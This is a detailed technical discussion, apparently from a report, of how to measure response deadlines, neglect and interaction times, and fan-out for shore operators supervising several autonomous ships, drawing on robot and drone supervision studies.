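- T_DL, the *response deadline*, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship, or one of its functions, safe in the same situation.

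They sort automation into four degrees by its response deadline:

| Degree of automation | Response deadline | What it means for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | T_DL = 0 | Has to stay at the controls |
| Partial | T_DL > 0, but the automation can't calculate it | Has to judge how long it is safe to be away |
| Constrained | T_DL > t, and the automation can calculate it | Can be away if the alert comes early enough |
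| Full | T_DL = ∞ | Is not needed |

Under constrained automation, the ship alerts the operator at least T_DL before a person has to take control. The condition for safety is

T_DL > T_MR

Engineers have to establish T_DL from the ship and its surroundings, while T_MR depends on the people and procedures ashore and has to be measured in separate experiments.

Each function of the ship has its own deadline, and the ship's deadline is the shortest of these. If the automation could navigate safely for two more hours but the engine will overheat in 20 minutes, the ship's deadline is 20 minutes.

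When the deadline passes without a response, the ship enters a *minimum risk condition*, such as stopping and holding its position until the operator takes control. Rødseth and colleagues avoid calling this a safe state, because a ship at sea with a stopped engine may not be safe. The consequences of a late response therefore depend on where the ship is. The owner may lose an hour if the ship is in open water with a working engine, but stopping in a narrow channel with a strong current could lead to an accident.

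An earlier paper by Fjørtoft and Rødseth, *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, defines the deadline slightly differently, as the time from when the automation detects a potential problem to when it must begin the fallback. Any delay in alerting the operator therefore uses up part of that time. Fjørtoft and Rødseth also recognise that some response times will exceed the deadline, and ask how the automation could take a first action before the operator is ready. Slowing the ship down would be an obvious option.

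### What a deadline can replace

Neglect time runs from when the operator leaves a ship until the ship requests help, and the response deadline runs from that request until the automation can no longer handle the problem. Suppose an operator leaves a ship at 9:00. At 17:00 its automation detects a problem that it can handle until 17:30, and sends a request. The neglect time is 480 minutes and the response deadline is 30 minutes.

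For safety, the deadline is a better measure than neglect time because it applies to the ship's current situation, while neglect time averages over situations that may be different. Engineers can also check parts of the deadline by calculation, without waiting years for enough emergencies to occur.

But the deadline does not measure workload. Two ships may both give 30 minutes' notice, one every 40 minutes and the other every 480. At 20 minutes per request, an operator can supervise three ships of the first kind and 25 of the second. Putting the deadline into the fan-out formula by mistake would give 30/20 + 1 = 2.5, or two ships. That is instead the number of ships that could all send a request at the same moment and have the operator start on each within 30 minutes, since a third ship would wait 40.

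An owner therefore needs both the deadline, which limits how long a request can wait, and the average time between requests, which replaces neglect time in the formula.

It may not always be possible to guarantee a deadline. A model can include coasts, weather and visibility, but Rødseth and colleagues think it is generally impossible to know what a person steering another ship will do in a complex situation. The automation can predict the most likely manoeuvre, but relying on that prediction may be too risky.

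The automation could instead assume the worst about what the other ship will do. Suppose two ships are six nautical miles apart on collision courses at right angles, both at 12 knots, and the automation reserves the last two miles for an emergency turn. If both hold their courses, the deadline is about 14 minutes away. If the other ship turns towards the first, they can approach each other at up to 24 knots, so the automation can guarantee only 10 minutes. For a ship first detected at three miles, the same calculation gives two and a half minutes, or less than a minute and a half if that ship can do 30 knots. Such a guarantee is sound, but in busy water it would be too short to be much use to an operator with several ships.

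Fjørtoft and Rødseth also describe a region of the envelope where the automation "may" cope, and a person has to step in if it finds no safe solution. They expect this with artificial intelligence methods, when nobody knows beforehand whether every case has a workable solution. There can still be a deadline in this region if the automation has a time limit for its search, after which it must request help. It would have to stop searching early, so some of its requests for help would be avoidable.

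The most serious gap is that the automation may not detect a problem. If the radar misses a small wooden boat, the ship sends no request and no deadline starts. Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working on how to ensure an envelope is complete. For undetected hazards, we still need to know how long a ship can safely go without a person looking at it, and we can't determine that by calculation alone.

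### What a quiet thousand hours reveals

Suppose an owner runs a trial of 1,000 ship-hours in which no ship needs help. It is tempting to conclude that the ships hardly ever will. If requests come at a constant average rate r, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1,000r). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a quiet trial is

r = ln(20) / 1,000 ≈ 3 per 1,000 hours

If a trial records no events in 1,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3 per 1,000 hours. The average neglect time is then at least about 333 hours. It could be far longer, but the trial can't show that. The rule of three gives this lower bound by dividing the observed time by three when no events occur.

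If a ship can be left alone for 333 hours, it needs 20 minutes of attention about once a fortnight at most, and the fan-out formula would allow one operator about a thousand ships, far more than anyone would propose. In quiet water, average workload therefore hardly limits the number of ships, and the limit has to come from something else, such as routine checks or two ships needing the operator at once.

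For safety, 333 hours is very little. If the owner accepts one failure in ten years of sailing, showing with 95% confidence that the ships meet that target would take thirty ship-years without a failure. A fleet of 25 ships would need over 14 months to sail that much. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 ship-years.

The evidence gets thinner still when the owner divides it by conditions. Suppose the ships spent a tenth of the 1,000 hours near the coast, a fifth of that in dense traffic, and a tenth of the dense traffic in fog:

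| Conditions | Hours without a request | Average neglect time is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 1,000 | 333 hours |
| Near the coast | 100 | 33 hours |
| Near the coast in dense traffic | 20 | 6.7 hours |
| Near the coast in dense traffic and fog | 2 | 40 minutes |

The figure in the last row is no better than the 40 minutes invented for the coast, yet it covers the conditions in which the operator most needs to know how long a ship can be left alone. Trials should therefore spend far more time in difficult water than ordinary voyages do. A simulator can provide fog on demand, but only with the hazards that someone thought to include.

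The calculation also assumes the hours are independent. Twenty-five ships sailing for 40 hours in the same calm weather produce 1,000 ship-hours, but those hours test the automation in only one spell of weather.

### What the operator believes

All these calculations concern what the ship can do, but an operator decides when to return to it partly by guessing, and may be wrong. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual neglect time mixes up how long a robot can operate by itself with how long a person estimates it can. Its model separates the two. The robot's ability sets an upper bound, the potential fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the gap between estimate and ability grows. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both predicted more robots per person than people managed, and the new model was more accurate.

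The simple fan-out formula shows why the gap matters. Suppose 25 machines can each run for 480 minutes and need 20 minutes of attention. An operator who believes they can run for only 240 minutes returns twice as often as necessary, so has time for only 240/20 + 1 = 13 machines. One who believes they can run for 960 minutes returns too late. If the machines stop when they need help, each works for 500 minutes out of every 980, and on average fewer than 13 of the 25 are active. Guessing half the true time therefore leaves about as many machines working as guessing double.

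To study this, a researcher has to know both times for every robot. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two computer games built for this purpose. The player directs robots that carry keys to locks, as in an escape room. While working with a robot, the player estimates how long it will keep going alone. After that, the player can't watch the robot directly and sees only a countdown and where the robot should be according to that estimate. The software counts the active robots every second.

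In the first game the robots travel in straight lines, so the time a robot can work alone can be calculated from its distance and speed. The second game adds walls, other traffic and lists of tasks. If the player returns to a robot early, the software estimates this time by adding the time the robot has already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path without detours. Perkins and colleagues warn that heavy traffic could make this projection inaccurate. The projection would be worse for a ship, because its planned track may last for days and no one knows when it will meet the next fishing boat.

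A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), tested the model in a new setting with more uncertainty, where it again outperformed two earlier models. Unlike those models, it has an upper bound, which it kept when the researchers corrected for measurement error.

In the doctoral dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) reports three successive experiments and concludes that the number of robots a person can handle depends on how well the person's attention matches the robots' ability, and that more autonomy alone doesn't raise it. Perkins also extends the model to commands given to a whole group, which allow larger teams but leave the person with less view of each robot and less control over it. An operator ashore might face the same trade-off when ordering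 ten ships to slow down ahead of a gale. One command would replace ten separate ones, but the operator wouldn't find out from it if one ship should have changed course instead.

The distinction between ability and belief probably matters at sea too. If ships reliably request attention, an operator who misjudges how long one can be left alone would still return in time. But an operator who doubts that the requests will come would keep checking every ship, as if they had underestimated that time.

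Experience is also slow to correct the guess. A player in an escape room finds out within minutes whether a robot stopped early, but an operator who has watched a ship for 1,000 quiet hours has the same evidence as the statistician, and can't tell whether it needs help once a fortnight or once a year. An experimenter could still record what operators believe by asking them, each time they leave a ship, when they expect it to need them next, and then compare their answers with the ship's log.

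## Measuring how long an intervention on a ship takes

Fan-out depends just as much on interaction time, which for the invented fleet is a round 20 minutes. To replace that figure with a measurement, an owner has to decide when an intervention begins and ends, because the same intervention can last less than a minute by one definition and 20 minutes by another.

### The parts of an intervention

An operator first has to notice that a ship needs attention, then rebuild an understanding of its situation, decide what to do, give the order, and watch until the danger has passed. Some of these steps may repeat. For example, if another vessel turns unexpectedly, the operator has to decide again.

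Olsen and Wood divide interaction time in a similar way, into four parts, which are monitoring the robots and selecting one, switching to its context, solving its problem, and expressing the command. In their experience, expressing the command is a minor part. Olsen and Goodrich think regaining context probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. Neither paper lists watching as a separate part, perhaps because a person in the maze could usually send a robot off and turn straight to the next one.

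A computer can take over some of this work by picking the robot that most needs help, so the person doesn't have to search for it. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that the person may then take longer to understand the situation without knowing why the computer chose that robot. A ship's alert that gave no reason could have the same effect.

Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* proposes a display to shorten this part for operators who have been busy with other ships. It would open with the alarm and show only what matters for that emergency, along with the automation's plan and a countdown to when the operator must decide. It would support decisions about the next one to ten minutes and leave anything faster to the automation. But if the automation misjudged the problem, the display would show the wrong information and delay the operator. Porathe had not yet tested the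 idea on operators, so this work doesn't show how many minutes it would save.

### What robot and drone studies timed

In the maze experiment by Crandall and colleagues, the computer gave each robot back to the student when the imposed neglect time ended, so the students never had to notice that a robot needed attention. They could stay with the robot for as long as they liked, so the measured time includes any time they chose to spend watching it.

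Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured interaction time differently. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on missions against air defences. Interaction time ran from when the operator selected a drone in difficulty to when the operator sent it a solution, and averaged 81.5 seconds.

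Cummings and Mitchell separately recorded how long a drone needed attention while the operator was idle and had not noticed. This averaged 263.7 seconds, more than three times the interaction time. They counted it as waiting, so anyone who uses only their interaction time leaves out the largest delay they found.

| Part | Olsen and Wood | Crandall and colleagues | Cummings and Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
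| Noticing | Included in monitoring and selection | Left out | Recorded separately, as waiting |
| Rebuilding awareness | Included | Included | Included |
| Deciding | Included | Included | Included |
| Giving the order | Included | Included | Included |
| Watching | Not listed | Included until the student left | Left out |

The boundaries between the stages of an intervention are harder to find. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from cursor tracking which drone a person was working on, but not when the person had understood the drone's situation. They suggest that physiological measurements or more carefully designed scenarios might help. Olsen and Goodrich mention eye tracking, which they consider hard to use in many of the places where robots work, though a desk ashore should be one of the easier places to use it.

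Olsen and Goodrich also offer a way to avoid timing interactions at all. An experimenter gives the person a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and uses the result to estimate free time (FT). Interaction time then follows from neglect time:

IT = NT × (1 − FT) / FT

For a ship in open sea with a neglect time of 480 minutes and 96% free time, this gives 480 × 0.04/0.96 = 20 minutes. If the experimenter had measured 95% or 97%, the result would be about 25 or 15 minutes. An error of one percentage point therefore changes the ship's interaction time by about a quarter, though it would hardly matter for a robot that needs constant help. Timing the interventions directly is probably better for ships.

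### Checks, requests and radio calls

The basic model uses a single interaction time for everything an operator does for a ship, which combines two kinds of work. The operator chooses when to make *scheduled checks*, such as MUNIN's hourly visits to each ship, while the ship or the traffic determines when *requests* arrive, such as an alert about a crossing vessel.

A ten-minute check and a ten-minute request every hour each take the same share of the operator's time. The operator can usually postpone a check by 15 minutes, or interrupt it halfway, without much harm, but a request may have a response deadline that rules out both. The fan-out formula assumes that the operator goes from one ship to the next without a gap, so it describes checks much better than requests.

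Checks and requests also affect each other. Crandall and colleagues treat a robot's recovery as depending partly on how long the person had neglected it, and they calculated interaction time only from robots neglected for the relevant period. An operator who checked a ship half an hour ago should likewise need less time to understand its next request than one who last looked at it yesterday. If an owner cuts the checks to save time, earlier measurements of how long requests take may no longer apply.

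Sometimes a check reveals a problem that the automation has missed. The log should then show a check up to that moment and an intervention from then on, because otherwise an emergency could be recorded as one long check.

How operators find out about problems also depends on their role. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, distinguish a backup operator, who follows the incoming information and decides whether to take over, from one who stays on standby until the system asks for help. With a backup operator, an experimenter has to start timing when the problem begins, because there may be no alert.

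Radio calls are a third kind of work. The callers choose when to call, and most calls are unrelated to faults in the automation. Cummings and Mitchell's participants also had to answer questions from simulated commanders, but the answers did not count as interaction with a drone.

Even short calls can reduce the number of ships an operator can supervise. Suppose there are two calls an hour for each ship near the coast, and each call takes two minutes. The calls then take 4 minutes in 60, or about 7% of the operator's time. Adding this to the ship's attention demand of one third gives 40%, so the operator can supervise two ships near the coast instead of three. Calls during an intervention on the same ship need to be treated separately, because the operator's time is already in the total.

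### A crossing encounter minute by minute

The *time to first useful action* matters most for safety. It runs from the ship's request to the first order that reduces the danger, and it must fit within the response deadline. The *time occupied*, which is how long the ship keeps the operator from other work, matters most for workload.

The time a supervisor takes to notice a request counts only towards the time to first useful action, because the ship is losing time but nobody is working on it yet. Time spent watching the ship is included only in the time the supervisor is occupied.

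An invented encounter shows how much the two can differ. A ship near the coast is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship, six nautical miles to the north-east, is heading west at the same speed, and if neither turns they will collide in about 21 minutes. The first ship must give way because the other is on its starboard side. Its radar shows a weak echo on the side it should turn towards, and because the automation cannot identify the echo, it requests help at 14:00.

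| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The alert appears ashore |
| 14:00:20 | The operator notices it and opens the ship's display |
| 14:00:50 | The operator takes control but leaves the course unchanged |
| 14:01 | The operator compares the radar picture with the chart |
| 14:02 | The camera shows that the weak echo is a small fishing boat |
| 14:03 | The operator compares possible turns |
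| 14:04 | The operator orders a turn of 40 degrees to starboard, which clears both vessels |
| 14:05 | The ship is on its new course, and the operator checks that the distances are developing as planned |
| 14:08 | The other ship calls by radio to ask what the first one intends |
| 14:10 | The fishing boat starts to move, and the operator checks that it will stay clear |
| 14:17 | The two ships pass about 1.7 nautical miles apart |
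| 14:18 | The operator orders the original heading |
| 14:19 | The operator checks the way back to the planned route and returns control to the automation |
| 14:20 | The operator finishes the log entry and is free |

The operator has control within a minute but takes the first useful action only after four minutes. If the automation reserves the last two miles for an emergency turn and the other ship holds its course, the deadline is at about 14:14, so the order comes ten minutes before it.

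Timing the intervention only until the operator takes control gives 50 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell's method, which times from selecting the vehicle to sending the solution, would give 3 minutes 40 seconds. The operator is occupied for much longer, 19 minutes 40 seconds. With the coastal neglect time of 40 minutes, the fan-out formula gives 49, 11 and 3 ships respectively.

Watching accounts for most of the difference. The collision regulations require a ship to check the effect of its manoeuvre until the other vessel is past and clear, but the operator may not have to do all of the checking. If the automation could reliably watch the two vessels and report any change, the operator might leave at 14:05 and come back at 14:18 to finish. The ship would then take less than seven minutes of the operator's time in each cycle of about an hour, so in theory one operator could supervise eight ships.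 But the operator would need extra time to understand the situation again after returning, and in this encounter the radio call and the fishing boat would both have interrupted the absence. Experimenters should record when the operator left and also whether the operator could safely have left.

### Evidence from captains and inland vessels

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners (people qualified to command a ship) online about how soon an experienced person is ready to act on a real merchant ship. They reasoned that an ordinary ship is "autonomous" from its captain's point of view while a junior officer runs the bridge. When the officer calls for help, the captain has to come and take over without knowing what has happened.

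Of the 47 captains, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, an average of about 11 times each. The researchers asked how long the captains needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. They also asked about each captain's most recent and most stressful emergency calls, including the *time budget*, or the time available to deal with the problem.

| Type of call | Average time needed | Average time budget |
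|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 minutes | – |
| Routine calls | 6.1 minutes | – |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

The averages suggest a margin of five to seven minutes, but some answers were far above average, up to 10 minutes for emergencies and 30 for routine calls. A captain who needs 10 minutes is too late for an emergency with the average time budget of 8.1 minutes. How often this happens depends on the time needed and the time available in each event, which the averages don't show. If captains tend to be slowest when the time budget is shortest, the real margin is much smaller than the averages suggest.

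Wróbel and colleagues conclude that urgency makes little difference to the response, and suggest that captains hurry to the bridge and only learn there how serious the problem is. Their conclusion fits the two kinds of emergency in the table but not the routine calls, which took twice as long. The correlation between experience and the time needed was almost exactly zero.

An operator ashore could be faster or slower than a captain. Captains have to walk to the bridge, sometimes from their beds, while an operator is probably already at a desk. But captains also have an officer to explain the situation. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 respondents rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective and 11 rated them as ineffective. An operator of a crewless ship has only the automation's messages, at least at first, so working out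 what an alarm means may take up the time saved by already being at a desk.

The survey has other weaknesses, which the researchers acknowledge. The sample is small, and the captains gave estimates from memory, sometimes of events that must have been confusing at the time. A simulator could replace these estimates with measurements. The survey also doesn't report how long the captains stayed on the bridge afterwards, so it helps an owner set a deadline but not calculate fan-out. Using its 2.9 minutes as the interaction time in the formula would allow 14 ships near the coast, assuming that every emergency ends the moment the captain understands it.

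Experiments have produced much shorter times. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites the first results of Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers will last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. This is best read as a lower limit, because a simple scenario leaves the person little to understand. Wróbel and colleagues also point out that studies with results of around 20 seconds or more assume that the person taking over is already in the control room.

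Even 20 seconds is long compared with takeover times in cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews experiments on drivers who take over from automation. The studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when another task has been occupying their minds. The slower response is a concern for supervising several ships, because the operator's other task will often be another ship in difficulty. The times themselves have little bearing on shipping, because a driver sits in the vehicle and can see the road by looking up.

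If operators can't respond sooner, the automation may give them more time. Christensen and colleagues tested AI models that interpret camera images and choose a cautious manoeuvre from a set of paths over open water, or hold the ship's position, until the operator takes over with a joystick. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds correctly interpreted most of what slower models did. They also tested the whole sequence, from alert to handover, on the water. A manoeuvre that starts within ten seconds would begin before most people had taken control, so it could extend the deadline. It would not necessarily reduce the time the operator spends on the intervention, because the operator still has to understand the original problem and bring the ship back to its route.

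### What to record besides the mean

Suppose a centre logs 100 requests. Eighty take 5 minutes each, fifteen take 40 minutes and five take 200 minutes. The mean is 20 minutes, as in the invented fleet, but the five longest requests account for half of the total time spent on requests. A manager who knew only the mean would plan for a steady series of 20-minute jobs and have no cover when a request keeps the operator away from every other ship for more than three hours.

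Cummings and Mitchell's drone data may show a similar pattern. Drones' needs went unnoticed for a mean of 263.7 seconds, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 239.7 seconds. Since a time can't be negative, a spread that large probably means many delays were short and a few were very long.

The log therefore needs every duration, along with the type of event and the voyage phase. An engine fault in open sea and a crossing ship near the coast should not share an average. For each intervention, these moments are worth recording:

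| Moment | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| The problem begins | Finding problems that the automation reported late or missed |
| The alert appears | Starting the response deadline |
| The operator opens the ship's display | Separating noticing from the rest |
| The operator takes control | Checking how quickly the handover itself works |
| The first useful order | Comparing the response with the deadline |
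| The operator leaves the ship | Calculating the time occupied |

It also helps to record what the operator was doing when the alert came and how long ago they last looked at that ship. If a shift or simulator session ends before the problem is resolved, the entry should give a minimum, such as "at least 25 minutes". Dropping unfinished cases removes mainly the long ones and makes the average too short.

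For the deadline, the slowest responses matter most, and they take many trials to find. Suppose an owner wants a response time that operators exceed in no more than 1% of cases. The chance that n independent trials include at least one from the slowest 1% is

1 − 0.99^n

With 299 trials, there is a 95% chance that the longest intervention time observed is at least as long as the true 99th percentile, so it is a reasonable upper estimate of that percentile. Covering five types of event in four voyage phases would take almost 6,000 trials, so owners will have to combine similar cases and use most of their trials for events with short deadlines.

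### Common mistakes in timing operators

The easiest people to time are rested volunteers who expect something to happen and are ready for the alert. An operator five hours into a quiet night shift may be thinking about something else, and will probably take longer to notice and understand a request. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, a Norwegian experiment, participants monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes before an event, but even 30 minutes is much shorter than a working shift. A better test would last a full shift, place the events at unpredictable times and include some shifts with no event.

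Crandall and colleagues advise measuring people with the same skills as the eventual users. For ships, the people measured should also have practised about as recently as those users will have. If operators seldom intervene and lose their skills, as Porathe expects, times measured in the week after training will underestimate how long interventions take a year later, and the owner will have to measure again.

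Speeding up the simulator causes a less obvious error. Cummings and Mitchell ran their simulation several times faster than real time to fit a mission of several hours into 30 minutes. This shortens a ship's manoeuvres but doesn't make people think faster. At four times normal speed, the 15 minutes between the operator's first turn and the return of control in the crossing encounter would shrink to less than four, while the operator would still need about three minutes to understand the situation and decide. The experimenter would record a time occupied of about eight minutes instead of twenty. The deadline would also shrink, from 14 minutes to three and a half, so an operator who would have met it with ten minutes to spare at sea would miss it by half a minute in the simulator.

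## Correcting fan-out for waiting, false alarms and dependence between machines

The fan-out formula is incomplete even when measured neglect and interaction times replace the invented ones. It assumes the operator reaches every ship the moment it needs attention, but in practice ships will sometimes wait. It also leaves out false alarms and the work that an order to one ship may create on another. Robotics researchers have proposed corrections for all three problems, but they disagree about whether waiting lowers or raises the number of machines one person can supervise.

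### Adding waits to the formula

Cummings and Mitchell divide the time a vehicle waits for its operator into three parts:

- *Interaction wait* (WTI): the operator is attending to the vehicle but is still working out what to do.
- *Queue wait* (WTQ): the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- *Wait from lost awareness* (WTSA): the operator hasn't realised that the vehicle needs anything. SA stands for situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

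Interaction time already includes the first part, so only the other two make up the wait time, WT:

WT = Σ WTQ_i + Σ WTSA_j  (i = 1 to X, j = 1 to Y)

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

FO is fan-out, X is the number of queues that build up, and Y is the number of periods in which lost awareness causes a wait. The brackets in IT(WTI) show that IT includes WTI, not that the two are multiplied.

Cummings and Mitchell put waiting time in the denominator because they regard it as time that should have gone into the interaction. A ship that waits 10 minutes and then needs 20 minutes of attention counts as needing 30. They offer the result as a more cautious upper limit, not as an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

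Cummings and Mitchell point out that people lose awareness of a situation when they are bored or trust the automation too much, as well as when too much competes for their attention. An operator with 25 quiet ships in open sea may therefore leave a ship waiting for a long time even when queueing causes almost no delay.

### How far the waits reduced drone capacity

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in the same experiment as their interaction times, with 12 people and four simulated drones each. They wanted to know whether better decision aids would shorten the waits, so they gave each group of three people a different version of the schedule display:

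| Version | Help from the computer |
|---|---|
| Manual | A table of times, with the next action expected from the operator |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | The timeline, with busy periods marked and changes suggested |
| Super-active | The timeline, with the computer arming and firing weapons unless the operator objects within 30 seconds |

Each participant flew an easier mission, with seven events that required a new plan, and a harder one with 13. Queue waits averaged 35 seconds, compared with 263.7 seconds for waits caused by lost awareness. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of total waiting time (including interaction waits) in the easier missions and 72% in the harder ones.

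In the harder missions, the corrected formula gave a limit 36% to 67% lower than the basic formula did. A 67% drop is possible only if the waits add up to more than twice the interaction time. The smallest drop was with the super-active version, but the limit still fell by 36% even though the operator mostly had to veto the computer's actions.

The active version did badly. When people using it had nothing urgent to do, they kept rearranging the schedule to avoid busy periods the computer had predicted, and overlooked drones that needed attention at that moment. A remote operations centre could have the same problem with a display that forecasts the evening's encounters so that the operator can plan around them.

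Each version had only three participants, which Cummings and Mitchell say limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Everyone had four drones throughout, so the experiment can't confirm the corrected limit. It only shows how much including the waits changes the calculated number. Going from seven events to 13 significantly lengthened both the queue waits and those from lost awareness, but not the interaction time. Waits recorded on a quiet day will therefore be too short to use in calculating the limit for a busy one.

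### Correcting the coastal figure

Without waits, the invented fleet's fan-out near the coast is 3. Suppose an operator supervises three coastal ships for 12 hours and handles 30 requests. The log shows 240 minutes of queue waits and 60 minutes in which a ship needed help and the operator hadn't noticed. Since NT and IT are averages for one cycle, the 300 minutes have to be divided by the 30 requests, which gives a WT of 10 minutes:

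FO = 40 / (20 + 10) + 1 ≈ 2.3

The operator can supervise two ships near the coast. Any wait would bring fan-out below three, but it stays at two or above until the average wait exceeds 20 minutes. In open sea, the same 10-minute wait would reduce fan-out from 25 to 17.

The formula is circular because the waits depend on the number of ships. An operator has shorter queues with two ships than with three, so a wait measured with three is too long for two. The owner should check each number of ships using waits measured with that number. Three ships failed with a measured wait of 10 minutes. If a second trial with two ships gave an average wait of 4 minutes, the formula would allow 40/24 + 1 ≈ 2.7, so two ships would pass. A single ship creates no queue, but the operator can still lose awareness.

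To tell the two kinds of wait apart, the centre has to log when each problem began, when the operator turned to it, and what the operator did in between. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as queueing if the operator went straight from one drone to the next, and as lost awareness if a drone needed help while the operator was idle. Neither rule fits well when an operator is absorbed in one ship and doesn't hear an alert from another. A button to acknowledge alerts would help, since any wait before the operator presses it is probably lost awareness and any wait afterwards is queueing. If a problem raises no alert, someone has to go back through the ship's recordings to find when it started.

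### Testing the formulas on teams of two to eight robots

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested several formulas against people's performance. They sort the measures of a team into three classes. *Interaction efficiency* covers how well a robot performs while a person attends to it, and *neglect efficiency* covers how well it performs alone. *Attention allocation efficiency* covers how well the person divides time among the robots, including how long they take to choose a robot and whether they choose the right one. The basic fan-out formula uses only the first two classes, and adding wait time brings in the third.

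Twelve people sent simulated robots into an unknown maze to fetch objects. To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for work such as identifying something in a camera image. Any robots still in the maze after eight minutes were lost. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. Each person worked with two, four, six and eight robots in separate sessions.

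The number of objects collected rose until there were six robots and then levelled off, while teams of six and eight lost more robots than smaller ones. The best team size was therefore between four and six. Crandall and Cummings then asked what four methods would have predicted from the sessions with each team size:

| Method | Predictions from the different sessions | Compared with the observed four to six |
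|---|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rose with the number of robots in the session | About right from eight robots |
| NT/IT + 1 | Rose almost in a straight line | In range from six or eight robots |
| NT/(IT + WT) + 1 | Fairly constant | Too low |
| Performance curves of Crandall and colleagues | 3, 3, 5 and 3 | Too low, except from six robots |

The basic formula did poorly because neglect time changed with team size. People with two robots had time to keep changing a robot's route before it arrived. People with eight left each robot alone until it reached its goal, and sent robots deeper into the maze, which took longer. Interaction time differed by only 2.34 seconds between the smallest and largest teams. For ships, using the average time between requests as the neglect time avoids this problem.

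Including waits made the formula's predictions steadier but too pessimistic. One experiment with twelve people is not enough to establish a general rule.

Crandall and Cummings also estimated how often people chose the robot that most needed them, by comparing their choices with those of a nearly optimal strategy found by simulation. The share of good choices fell as the robot team grew. None of the four methods directly measures how well people make this choice.

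They therefore built a simulation that used the whole range of recorded behaviour instead of averages, including how robots performed with and without attention, which robot people selected, and how long the selection took. Averaged over 10,000 runs, its predictions were reasonably accurate for the team size the data came from, especially for objects collected, and followed the general trend for other sizes. It tended to predict slightly too few objects collected and slightly too many robots lost. The predictions got worse the further the team size was from the one measured, particularly when the data came from two robots. An owner who has tested operators with two ships should therefore be cautious about predicting how they would do with eight.

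*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) reports a follow-up study with 64 people. On average, they could not effectively manage more than six vehicles, and many didn't realise it. They could have left the surplus vehicles outside the maze without penalty, but the average person with eight sent more than six inside within the first minute. In the last minute they hurried to get vehicles out, often too late. Operators' own estimates of how many ships they can supervise are therefore a poor substitute for measurement.

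### Why waiting can also raise the number

Mau and Dolan (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their simulations, the largest team a person could manage was always at least as large as fan-out. They call fan-out a lower bound for any practical situation, where jobs differ in length or arrive irregularly.

The order in which the operator takes the jobs is part of the explanation. *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives the example of two robots that need help at the same time, one for 10 units of time and the other for 5. If the operator starts with the long job, the robots are out of action for 10 and 15 units, or 25 in total. Starting with the short job reduces the total to 20, with the robots out of action for 5 and 15 units.

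When the second request arrives later, the operator has to decide whether to interrupt the first job. Mau and Dolan assume that an interrupted job has to start again from the beginning. Under that assumption, interrupting reduces the total downtime if

a₂ + 2Δt < a₁

where a₁ and a₂ are the lengths of the first and second jobs and Δt is the time between the two requests. An operator on a 20-minute job should interrupt it for a 5-minute one only within the first seven and a half minutes.

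They tested a method based on this rule with 25 simulated robots, each with a neglect time of 180 units, and counted how many robots the operator could serve in that time:

| Average job lengths | NT/IT | First come, first served | Mau and Dolan's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 12 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| 5, 25 or 45 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| 5, 45 or 85 | 4 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| 5, 85 or 165 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 6.5 |

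An operator who served robots in order of arrival handled slightly fewer robots than the averages suggest. The gain came from choosing short jobs, and it was largest where job lengths varied most. But in the second row, about 14 of the 25 robots were still waiting when time ran out, and those with long jobs tended to be among them.

Mau and Dolan can accept idle robots because they care about the work the whole team does. In *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau (2007) reasons that more robots can get more work done without taking more of the person's time, so an idle robot is no great loss as long as others are busy. Cummings and Mitchell treat the same idleness as lost capacity.

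For the invented fleet, the two views differ by a factor of two. With four ships near the coast, each ship waits 20 minutes in every round. Someone who accepts that wait can say the operator supervises four ships. With the same 20 minutes included, the corrected formula gives 40/(20 + 20) + 1 = 2 ships.

When requests are perfectly regular, the fourth ship adds nothing, because four ships that are each properly looked after for 60 minutes out of every 80 are worth as much as three looked after all the time. If requests are irregular, an operator with three ships will sometimes have two waiting and at other times have nothing to do. A fourth ship fills some of that idle time, so the fleet gets more done, although each ship waits longer.

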